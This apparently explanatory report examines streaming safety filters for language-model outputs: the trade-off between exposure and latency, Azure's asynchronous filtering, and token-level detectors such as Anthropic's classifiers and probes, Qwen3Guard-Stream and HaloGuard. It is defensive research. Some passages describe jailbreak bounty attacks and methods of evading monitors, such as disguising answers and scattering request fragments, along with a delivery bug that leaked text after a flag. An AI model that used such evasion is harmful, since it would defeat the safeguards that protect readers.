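The formula, C + r·d, is r times the wait when a service checks first, which is C/r + d seconds. So each second that a service saves by showing text first can let through as many harmful tokens as the model writes in a second. At 50 tokens a second, saving 4.3 seconds means an exposure of up to 215 tokens. The table compares the wait and the exposure for a 600-token answer.

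| Tokens per chunk | Time per check | Wait for first text if checked first | Largest exposure if shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 s | 0.2 s | 12 tokens |
| 50 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 65 tokens |
| 200 | 0.3 s | 4.3 s | 215 tokens |
| 200 | 3 s | 7 s | 350 tokens |
| 600 (whole answer) | 3 s | 15 s | 600 tokens |

The top row uses the fast filter that Yu and colleagues timed. Showing text first would save readers about a quarter of a second there, which hardly seems worth showing them even 12 tokens of harmful text. In the bottom row, a slow checker reads the complete answer, so showing text first saves a lot of time, but readers see all of the harmful text. Showing text first therefore makes most sense when a product needs a slow checker and it is acceptable for readers to see text that is later rejected.

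Faster models weaken the case for showing text at once. At 200 tokens a second, the time saved falls from 4.3 seconds to 1.3, and the text shown before withdrawal grows from 215 tokens to 260.

### Copyright protection

Microsoft suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where speed matters and the developer can add a way to remove text after it appears. Customers who use the filter take on a legal risk as well as the risk to readers.

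Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, which sets the commitment's conditions, excludes text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected after delivery. For code, the customer keeps the protection only by complying with the licence that the filter cites. The streaming guide is less definite, saying only that text flagged late might not be covered.

The conditions make no exception for text that the app then removes, so in the "Hey Jude" example the customer would have no protection for the lyrics even if they disappeared within seconds. As written, the exclusion applies only to text that the filter flags. A customer who met all the other conditions could still be protected for lyrics that the filter missed altogether, but not for lyrics that it flagged after they appeared. The exclusion covers writing assistance, so it affects the creative writing tools for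 which Microsoft recommends the mode.

### How access widened

Microsoft announced the feature in 2023 and planned to offer it only to customers approved for modified content filters, the same group that could apply to switch filters off. It opened the feature to every Azure OpenAI customer in May 2024, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. The copyright exclusion took effect on 21 May 2024.

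Microsoft's option to filter text after showing it is no longer a preview, and any customer with permission to edit the filter settings can turn it on, so Microsoft now treats late filtering as an ordinary product choice. This is weak evidence that showing text before filtering it does little harm, because the announcement cites faster responses, not safety results, and by default Microsoft still checks text first.

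### China's duty to remove illegal content

Chinese law also affects whether a chatbot needs a way to withdraw text. Article 14 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A company that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures "such as stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal" (unofficial English translation). It must also correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

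The three measures apply to the model, the server and the reader's screen, which are the places where a service can still act. The words "such as" mean that the article doesn't require a company to delete text from the screen in every case. It also sets no deadline beyond "promptly", and doesn't specify whether removal includes the copy in the user's saved conversation. But if illegal text is already on display, removal is the only one of the three measures that can deal with it.

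Article 14 doesn't permit companies to show text first and remove it afterwards. Article 9 of the same rules makes them responsible as producers of the content, and Article 4 requires the service to comply with legal bans on various kinds of content. A company that removed illegal text after showing it would still have delivered it.

Companies that check every answer before showing it also have reason to build a removal feature. Their filters will miss some illegal answers, and because Article 15 requires them to accept complaints from the public, they may learn of one long after someone has read it.

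## The case for scoring text as it is written and stopping partway

Very small chunks shorten both the wait for checked text and the exposure to unchecked text. In the extreme case, a detector scores every token. Suppose each score takes 10 milliseconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second. By the earlier formulas, a service that checks text before showing it would delay the opening words by 0.03 seconds. A service that shows text before checking it would let through one or two harmful tokens before stopping the answer, so the app would have almost nothing to remove.

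Those figures assume that the detector recognises harm as soon as it begins, which is hard without seeing the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on complete answers, then had it judge answers after every token. It wrongly stopped 37% of harmless answers, compared with 7% when it could read to the end. Their own detector, built from the same model but trained on individual tokens, wrongly stopped 2% and still caught 97% of the harmful answers. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so a real product would probably see more errors. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a detector needs training on unfinished text.

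### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

In January 2025, Anthropic published one such design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). One classifier checks the requests sent to a Claude model, and another checks its answers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. To train the classifiers, the team had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each category, then translated, paraphrased and disguised them for variety.

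The classifier for answers is itself a language model with a small added layer called a "value head". At each token, this layer uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. A 600-token answer gets 600 estimates, and the service stops the answer at the first one above its threshold. The classifier can keep its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once.

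During training, each answer has a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

where p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how far the estimate is from the label. It equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so an estimate of 0.9 on a harmful answer costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.3. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps to keep the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely, and λ sets how much it counts.

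This method gives every prefix of the pesticide answer the label 1, including those that end within the 300 harmless tokens at the start. But many harmless answers begin in a similar way, and their prefixes have the label 0. Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's estimate equals the share of training answers with that beginning that turn out to be harmful. If one in 50 is harmful, the best estimate is 0.02. The classifier therefore learns to forecast whether an answer will turn out to be harmful, even though nobody has marked where the harm begins.

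### Why a stop is final

Sharma and colleagues considered two ways of calculating p_t. The simpler one uses the value head's latest number, and the other uses its highest number so far, the cumulative maximum.

If the value head gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 for three consecutive tokens, the cumulative maximum is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the service stops at the second token, so the reader never receives the third, and its lower score cannot reverse the decision. Training on the cumulative maximum accounts for this, because one high score in a harmless answer raises the loss for every later prefix.

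The cumulative maximum gave better results, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token produces a correction. The team therefore moved gradually from one method to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the value head's output at token t. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training is three quarters complete.

Stopping partway also depends on the software that delivers the text. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version, one attack seemed to defeat it completely. The team then found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

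### What the first version cost

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get the early version to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

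An improved version was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. These results are for both classifiers together, so they don't show how much of the protection came from scoring the answer token by token.

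### Reading the request and the answer together

The classifier for answers could be evaded because it could not see the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could ask the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request. Attackers could also scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text. Such disguises usually make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut its accuracy from 74% to 49% and another cut it to 32%. Because the size of the drop varied, attackers may be able to find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

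The team addressed this with a classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. It roughly halved the number of serious weaknesses that attackers found per thousand attempts, but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

To reduce computation, the team split the work into two stages, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. A lightweight classifier passed only the exchanges it flagged to a more accurate one. Flagging a harmless exchange used some extra computing time but did not cause a refusal, so the team could set the first classifier to flag generously. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage still accounted for roughly 77% of the computation because it had to read everything, so the team looked for a lighter replacement.

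### A probe on the model's own activations

A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it writes. The team's detector that uses the least compute, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score called a logit. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability of harm, and a positive logit means that harm is more likely than not.

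The probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of what is needed. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The disadvantage, as *Predict, Don't React* points out, is that this kind of detector needs access to the model's internals and is specific to one model. A company that rents a model would usually need a detector that reads only the text.

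A single token can get a high score by mistake, so the team averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the answer continues. Averaging also delays the reaction to real harm. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average becomes positive only at the ninth harmful token. In use, the software blends each new logit into a running average, so it stores one number instead of 16.

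### Two answers with the same beginning

The first version's training method creates a problem when two answers share a harmless opening but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The labels push the opening's score towards 1 for the dangerous answer and towards 0 for the harmless one, so it settles at 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will continue, but the opening itself is harmless, and a service that stopped there would cut off both answers.

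Cunningham and colleagues address this by giving the tokens different weights in the loss:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), where w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ)

Here z_t is the averaged logit at token t, σ is the sigmoid, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions u. The parameter τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

A harmful answer might have just two scored positions, with a score of −4 in the harmless opening and 2 in the dangerous part. The weights are then about 0.0025 and 0.9975. Because the whole answer is labelled harmful, the score of −4 is badly wrong, with a cross-entropy of 4.02, but after weighting it adds only 0.01 to the loss. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high score.

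In a harmless answer, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores 3, that one position gets 92% of the weight. This matches how the detector is used, since a single confident mistake ends the answer. The probe let the fewest attacks through when the team used both the weighting and the 16-token average.

### The two-stage system in use

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

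final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is −0.7, or a probability of 0.33. The classifier's score corrects a false alarm from the probe. Combining the two works well partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

The team ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The table compares this system with the earlier designs.

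| Design | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier type of system. But their own figure for the earlier type is 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The reduction in compute is far larger. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads the prompt and response together, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the earlier pair of classifiers. If that pair still added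 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, and nobody got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, expert attackers outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage version without the probe. All these systems screen only for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for harassment or self-harm would face many more borderline answers, so its refusal rate might not be as low.

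### Marking where the harm begins

Anthropic's detectors learn from labels on complete answers. Other teams label individual tokens, which requires a way to decide where an answer becomes harmful.

Li and colleagues used a language model to mark the harmful sentences in 29,000 answers. A program then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, leaving out words such as "of" and "the" because they carry little of the meaning. This method is crude, since an ordinary noun in a dangerous sentence gets the same label as the name of a poison. The team also tried two alternatives, including asking a capable model to pick out the harmful words, but found both less reliable.

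Their detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, also learns to judge the complete answer. An extra term in its loss keeps the two judgements consistent:

L_logic = −ln(1 − c_answer + c_answer · c_token)

Here c_answer is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful, and c_token is the highest score of any token. If c_answer is 0.9 and c_token is 0.2, the term is 1.27. If c_token rises to 0.95, the term falls to 0.05. The detector therefore learns that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. The part that judges complete answers is needed only in training, so the team removes it before use.

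Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, instead look for a single turning point in each harmful answer. Several language models continue each prefix of the answer, and a classifier labels the completed texts. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the prefix becomes a candidate. Because some models produce harmful continuations from almost any opening, another model then checks whether the prefix alone is already unsafe. The first token that passes both tests is the turning point, and every token from there on gets the answer's original label.

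### Detectors that judge the request instead

A detector can learn the wrong pattern even from accurate labels. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues' filter, about 98% of harmful answers were harmful from the first token. A detector could do well on such data by scoring the request and ignoring the answer.

To test whether their detector relied on the answer or the request, the team prepared 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway and the other never did. The detector stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the harmless answer. A detector that relied on the answers should sometimes have made that mistake, so the team concluded that theirs relied mostly on the request.

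The remedy was a set of 106,043 new training answers in which every harmful answer had a harmless counterpart. About half of the harmful answers opened with a harmless passage. The team generated the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so it knew exactly where the harmful text began. Errors within 16 tokens of that point counted three times as much in the loss.

In an early attempt at these pairs, different models wrote the harmless and harmful versions. The detector's score on matched pairs rose to 88%, but its average on six standard tests barely changed. The detector had probably learned to recognise the models' writing styles, so the team then had the same model write both versions.

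The released detector averages the weights of the original and corrected models. It scores better on the standard tests than the corrected model alone, but is somewhat worse at detecting harm that begins partway through an answer.

### Forecasting harm without a turning point

A detector trained on turning points flags text only once it is already harmful. *Predict, Don't React* describes StreamGuard, which estimates how likely harm is to follow. Its training labels also come from sampled continuations, but each label is the average of their scores rather than a turning point. In the main version, four language models each write four continuations of a prefix, and a classifier scores all 16.

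Suppose 12 of the 16 are clearly harmful and the other four are harmless. StreamGuard labels that prefix 0.75. Zhao and colleagues' method would label it safe, because 75% is below the 85% cut-off. The average keeps information that the cut-off discards, and nobody has to decide exactly where the harm begins. The labels also attach to pieces of text, so the team could reuse them to train detectors that divide text into tokens differently.

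A forecast can justify stopping an answer that contains nothing harmful yet, but it depends on which models write the continuations. If those models are less cautious than the one the service uses, the detector may overestimate the danger. When the team labelled each prefix by its worst continuation instead of the average, the detector missed fewer harmful answers, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless answers to alarming-sounding requests, up from 4.5%.

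### Using a classifier that already exists

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling tokens. They argue that a classifier trained on complete answers must already pick up signs of danger as it processes the text, and that a detector only needs to expose them. They expose these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a program that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as violence.

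1. The classifier reads a collection of safe and unsafe texts, and the autoencoder records how strongly each feature responds to each text.
2. A formula ranks the features. It takes a feature's average on unsafe texts minus its average on safe ones, and divides by the sum of the two standard deviations. A feature with averages of 3 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 scores 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7.
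3. The detector keeps the best features, typically 32.
4. For each new token, it multiplies the strength of each of these features by the feature's score and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can use autoencoders that others have published, but they trained their own for their main experiment. The method still avoids the need to label tokens, which matters most when a company often changes its rules.

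NExT-Guard's results are harder to interpret. They use F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best rival that also scores answers as they are written. But the lead comes entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and that rival scored 63.7. On the other two sets, the rival averaged 1.6 points higher.

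### The same answer under each method

The pesticide answer, which turns harmful after token 300, shows how much the training labels differ. The table covers the case where each method finds the turning point correctly.

| Detector | Label for token 100 (harmless) | Label for token 400 (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Harmful, because the complete answer is | Harmful |
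| Anthropic's probe (2026) | The same, but with little weight if the probe scores it low | Harmful |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmless | Harmful if it belongs to a noun, verb or adjective |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Unsafe |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Safe | Unsafe |
| StreamGuard | The average risk of continuations from there | The average risk of continuations from there |
| NExT-Guard | None | None |

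On six standard English tests, judging unfinished text is only slightly less accurate than judging complete answers. Zhao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter classifier for complete answers averaged an F1 of 83.6, and their streaming detector of the same size averaged 80.4. StreamGuard averaged 81.9. HaloGuard 2.0 also averaged 83.6, although its developers had used errors on the same six tests to design its corrective training.

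Even with these scores, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones across the six tests. The tests include many borderline answers, so the error rate on everyday traffic should be lower. But the tests are also closer to what a general-purpose filter handles than the narrow weapons topics behind Anthropic's 0.05% figure.

### Deciding when to stop

A detector that scores every token has many chances to be wrong. Suppose each token in a harmless answer has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. If one alarm is enough to stop an answer, about 5.8% of 600-token answers will end early. If the rule requires two alarms in a row, only about 0.0006% will. Real scores for neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, so requiring two alarms helps less in practice, but the benefit explains why few of these systems act on a single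 moderately high score.

Zhao and colleagues require two consecutive flagged tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 does too, but adds an exception for very high scores. It stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. Here is how the rule works on an invented series of scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
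| Score | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Token 2 passes 0.70, but token 3 does not, so the answer continues. Tokens 5 and 6 both pass 0.70, so the detector flags the answer at token 6. The verdict would stand even if later scores were low. Without the requirement for two in a row, the 0.70 threshold would have ended the answer at token 2. With only the 0.975 threshold, the answer would have continued to token 7.

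The exception matters for very short answers. A rule that needs two high scores in a row can't stop a two-token harmful answer that scores 0.40 and 0.98, but the 0.975 threshold catches it at the second token. Lenin and colleagues rejected any rule for their English detector that could not stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are so rare in standard tests that a rule can miss all of them and still score well. Their multilingual version needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't stop harmful answers of one or two tokens.

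Li and colleagues count flagged tokens across the whole answer and stop when the total reaches k. With k set to 3 and a threshold of 0.70, the series above would end at token 6, because tokens 2, 5 and 6 are flagged. Raising k increased the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers the detector caught from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

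Counting flags across the whole answer makes long harmless answers more likely to be stopped by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags one token in 200, a harmless 600-token answer collects three flags on average, enough to stop it when k is 3. A rule based only on neighbouring tokens is less sensitive to length.

### Tokens or sentences

Yu and colleagues argue that one token carries too little meaning to support a stable decision, so their detector, SentGuard, gives a verdict only at punctuation marks. They trained it first on complete conversations and then added unfinished ones, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. It can also label a text "uncertain", and a service can then keep monitoring the answer instead of stopping it.

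If the argument is right, a detector that checks tokens should raise more false alarms. The team compared SentGuard with Zhao and colleagues' detector by counting the harmless answers that each one flagged at any point.

| Test set | SentGuard (sentences) | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% |

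The averages are nearly the same, at 8.1% and 8.5%. The gap is larger on the team's own test set, where the token detector flagged 12.6% of harmless answers and SentGuard flagged about 4.8%. That set includes the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and SentGuard's training data came from the same project. The two detectors also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from checking sentences. A fairer test would take one trained detector and compare its results when it can act at every token with its results when it can act only at the end of each sentence.

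Zhao and colleagues' streaming detector processes each token only once and produces a score as it goes. This answers another objection from Yu and colleagues, that checking tokens means running the detector too often. The objection does apply to a classifier that rereads the whole answer at each check. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the running time of such a classifier grew much faster than the length of the answer.

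In practice the two approaches are more similar than they sound. A token detector's score for a word also depends on the preceding text. Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens, more than SentGuard's typical chunk of about ten.

### Running alongside the model or holding text back

Most of these detectors can run alongside the model, scoring one token while the model writes the next. This adds no delay as long as the detector keeps up. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one chip checks 64 answers at once. That figure is the time for each step, 23.7 milliseconds, divided by the 64 answers. Each step checks only one token of each answer, so the detector can check about 42 tokens a second in any one answer. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the detector will be about 94 tokens behind by the end of a 600-token answer. The developers expect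 better software to make single-answer checks much faster, and a detector could also process several new tokens in one step.

A service can instead hold each token until the detector has scored it, much as SentGuard does with its chunks. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, the reader would not notice the delay. But the stopping rule may need several tokens to react, and by then the service will have released the earlier ones. To withhold those too, the service has to buffer at least as many tokens as the rule needs. At 50 tokens a second, a 16-token buffer delays the text by about a third of a second. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this for companies that cannot tolerate any leak of the most dangerous material.

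A service that holds text back can also rewrite it. Zhao and colleagues tested their detector in a system called CARE, which keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the detector flags text as unsafe, CARE discards it and has the model try again with guidance towards a safer answer, up to five times. With a small model and mostly harmful requests, the share of answers that one automated judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or about 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The average would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because few answers would need a retry.

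## How much harmful text gets out before the filter reacts?

The exposure formula, C + r·d, counts the harmful text that reaches the reader while a filter collects and checks a chunk. It assumes that the filter detects harmful text as soon as it has read some of it. If a detector scores every token in 10 milliseconds but its score passes the threshold only after 100 harmful tokens, the reader still receives about 100 of them.

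Researchers disagree about how well detectors judge unfinished text. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao and colleagues found that their detector usually flags harm in the sentence where it begins, and is only about two points less accurate than a classifier that reads complete answers. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that such detectors cut off many harmless answers because they judge them without the text that follows, and that they also miss harm that attackers disguise. Both findings can be true because the two teams tested different kinds of answers.

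### When an early verdict can be right

Suppose 100 answers to the same pesticide question begin with the same 300 harmless tokens, and two of them then give instructions for making a poison. At token 300, all 100 answers are still identical. A detector that stops every answer there prevents all the harm but also cuts off 98 harmless answers. A detector that reacts ten tokens after the instructions begin lets out 20 harmful tokens in total and can leave the other 98 answers alone.

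The opening is harmless, so the reader sees nothing harmful while the detector waits. The detector therefore doesn't need to predict when the text will turn harmful, as long as it recognises the change quickly.

Detection is easier when someone asks for a poison recipe and the answer begins "Sure, step 1". A detector that reads the request along with the answer can confidently flag it within a few tokens. Some harmful answers open harmlessly but still contain a clue. Li and colleagues describe an answer that first says poaching is illegal, then continues "However, for those who are determined" and gives a guide. Their detector reacts to the "However", but a detector that stopped at every "However" would cut off too many harmless answers to be useful.

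A filter can judge an answer correctly from its opening when the harm starts early or is evident from the request. Answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later are much harder to judge early, and most published tests contain few of them.

### Anthropic's truncation test

Sharma and colleagues graded complete answers in most of their automated tests, so a classifier could have passed even if it flagged an answer only after the dangerous part had appeared. To check for this, they ran a separate test on 10,000 answers sampled from jailbreak attempts to get information about chemical weapons.

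1. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts, some at the request and some during the answer.
2. Where only the classifier for answers had caught the attempt, the team cut the answer at the first token whose score passed the threshold. The remaining fragment was what a user would have seen.
3. A language model compared each fragment with the answer that a model without safety training gave to the same question.
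4. It judged 117 fragments harmful, which is 1.17% of all attempts.

The 1.17% figure understates how often answers caught midway leaked harmful fragments, because the 10,000 attempts include requests that the system refused, which produced no answer to leak. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many answers were caught midway, so the actual share can't be calculated.

Another of their tests allows a rough estimate of how often the check on answers let out a harmful fragment before stopping an attempt. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, the check on requests cut the success rate of attacks from about 14% to 2%, and the check on answers cut it further to 0.5%. If the two checks blocked attacks in the same proportion in the truncation test, the check on answers caught about 1,070 attempts, and 117 harmful fragments would be about 11% of that number. The two tests used different classifiers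 and different attacks, so the true share could be well above or below 11%.

The system never blocked about 330 other attempts. Even if all of those produced harmful answers, counting the 117 late stops as successful attacks too would raise the total by more than a third, to about 447.

The test labelled each fragment as a whole, so it didn't measure how many harmful tokens got out. A fragment that contained one useful step could still have been labelled harmless. That may be acceptable for chemical weapons, where a small part of a procedure is often of little use. It would be a poor standard for harassment or encouragement of self-harm, where one sentence can cause harm.

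### The 128 tokens that arrived after the flag

The truncation test assumed that delivery stops at the flagged token. In Anthropic's earlier bug bounty, however, the software error let through up to 128 more tokens.

That is about 96 words. The average answer in a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges was 607 tokens long, so the error could release about a fifth of a typical answer after the classifier had made the right decision.

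A test that cuts stored answers at the flagged token can't detect this kind of error, because the text never passes through the delivery software. Participants in the bounty exposed it by attacking the working system and submitting what they had received. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to attack the delivery system as well as the classifier.

A team could also run a simpler check by sending an answer with a known harmful passage through the complete system, then comparing the token that the classifier flagged with the last token that reached the reader's device. The gap would reflect software errors, network delays, any time the detector spent catching up with the model, and delays from grouping tokens. For example, the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built to read requests and answers together evaluates new tokens in batches, so a harmful token may have to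 wait for the rest of its batch.

### How soon the detectors react

Li and colleagues report that their detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, needs on average only the first 18% of a harmful answer to detect it. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

These percentages give the position of the stop within the answer, not the delay after the harm began. In the 600-token pesticide answer, a stop at 18% would come at token 108, nearly 200 tokens before anything harmful. The reader would see no harmful text, but the stop would have been based on a guess about what was coming. If the harm had begun with the first token, the same stop would have let out 108 harmful tokens.

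The team's dataset allows a rough estimate of how much harmful text reaches the screen. Its harmful answers to harmful requests average about 416 words in 21 sentences. About 46% of those sentences are harmful, and harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the answers. Based on these averages, the first 18% of a typical answer would be about 75 words in four sentences, roughly two of them harmful.

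Zhao and colleagues measured the delay more directly. They asked people to mark the sentence where each answer first became unsafe or controversial, rather than the exact token, because annotators often disagree about the token. They discarded the answers on which the annotators were inconsistent, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within the marked sentence in about 86% of the remaining 813 answers.

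The detector was slower on 569 examples that included the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It caught about 67% of those within 128 tokens. Reasoning is often rambling, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. But many products hide the reasoning, so readers may not see any harmful text even if the detector reacts slowly there.

On a test made of reasoning and answers, the streaming detector with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 85.4, slightly higher than the 84.0 of the version that reads everything first. Across seven English tests, the streaming version averaged slightly lower, at 81.8 compared with 83.7.

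*Predict, Don't React* used the same 813 answers to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream. The paper counts a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence and late if it comes afterwards.

| Detector | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
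| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

All six detectors missed more answers than they caught late, and a missed answer exposes the reader to all of its harmful text. Suppose 100 harmful answers each contain 300 harmful tokens. A detector stops 95 of them ten tokens after the harm begins and misses the other five. The 95 caught answers release 950 harmful tokens, and the five missed ones release 1,500. Halving the reaction time would reduce the total by 475 tokens, while halving the misses would reduce it by 725.

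### What the timing test leaves out

The test behind these on-time rates has three weaknesses. One is that the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 answers. Only about 73 answers become harmful later, and a detector could miss 60 of those and still be on time in more than 92% of all cases. The test therefore barely measures how well a detector handles answers like the pesticide one.

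A flag also counts as on time no matter how early it comes, so a detector that flagged every answer at its second token would almost always be on time.

Finally, every answer in the test is unsafe, so a detector can't raise a false alarm. Precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, is therefore always 100%, and the F1 score, which normally reflects both missed harm and false alarms, reflects only missed harm. StreamGuard 8B's F1 of 97.5 is equivalent to catching 95.1% of the answers. *Predict, Don't React* reports false alarms on a separate set of answers.

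### Detectors that react to the request

A detector that used only the request could do very well on a test like this. The base detector that Lenin and colleagues tested came close to ignoring the answer. On matched pairs, it stopped only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of cases. On answers that turned harmful, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began.

Most of those flags came before any harmful text appeared. But the detector never flagged about 40% of the harmful answers, and it stopped the harmless answer in nearly half of the pairs.

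The same pattern appeared in ordinary tests. In an intermediate version of the detector, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens. At the first token, the average score was 0.59 for harmless answers that the detector later flagged and 0.24 for those it didn't. The difference must have come from the request, because so little of the answer existed at that point.

The detector had learned this tendency from training data in which nearly every harmful answer was harmful from the start. Many standard tests have a similar bias, which is why the base detector still reached an average F1 of 72.8.

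Choosing a detector by its F1 score can make its timing worse. Lenin and colleagues measured onset recall, which is how well a detector catches harm that begins partway through an answer. In an earlier round of development, they compared a corrected model with an equal blend of the corrected and base models. The corrected model had higher onset recall (72.6% compared with 47.6%) but a lower F1 score (76.3 compared with 81.0). The team released an equal blend, and acknowledges that a service more concerned with catching harm early may prefer a model closer to the corrected one.

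The team generated the matched pairs with the same process as the corrective training data, so the pairs favour detectors trained on that data. They are therefore better evidence that the base detector fails than that the corrected model succeeds.

### Counting any flag as a success

Anthropic's 2026 tests of its probe on recorded attacks have a different weakness. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons. They graded each complete answer for harm, but counted the attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even on the last token.

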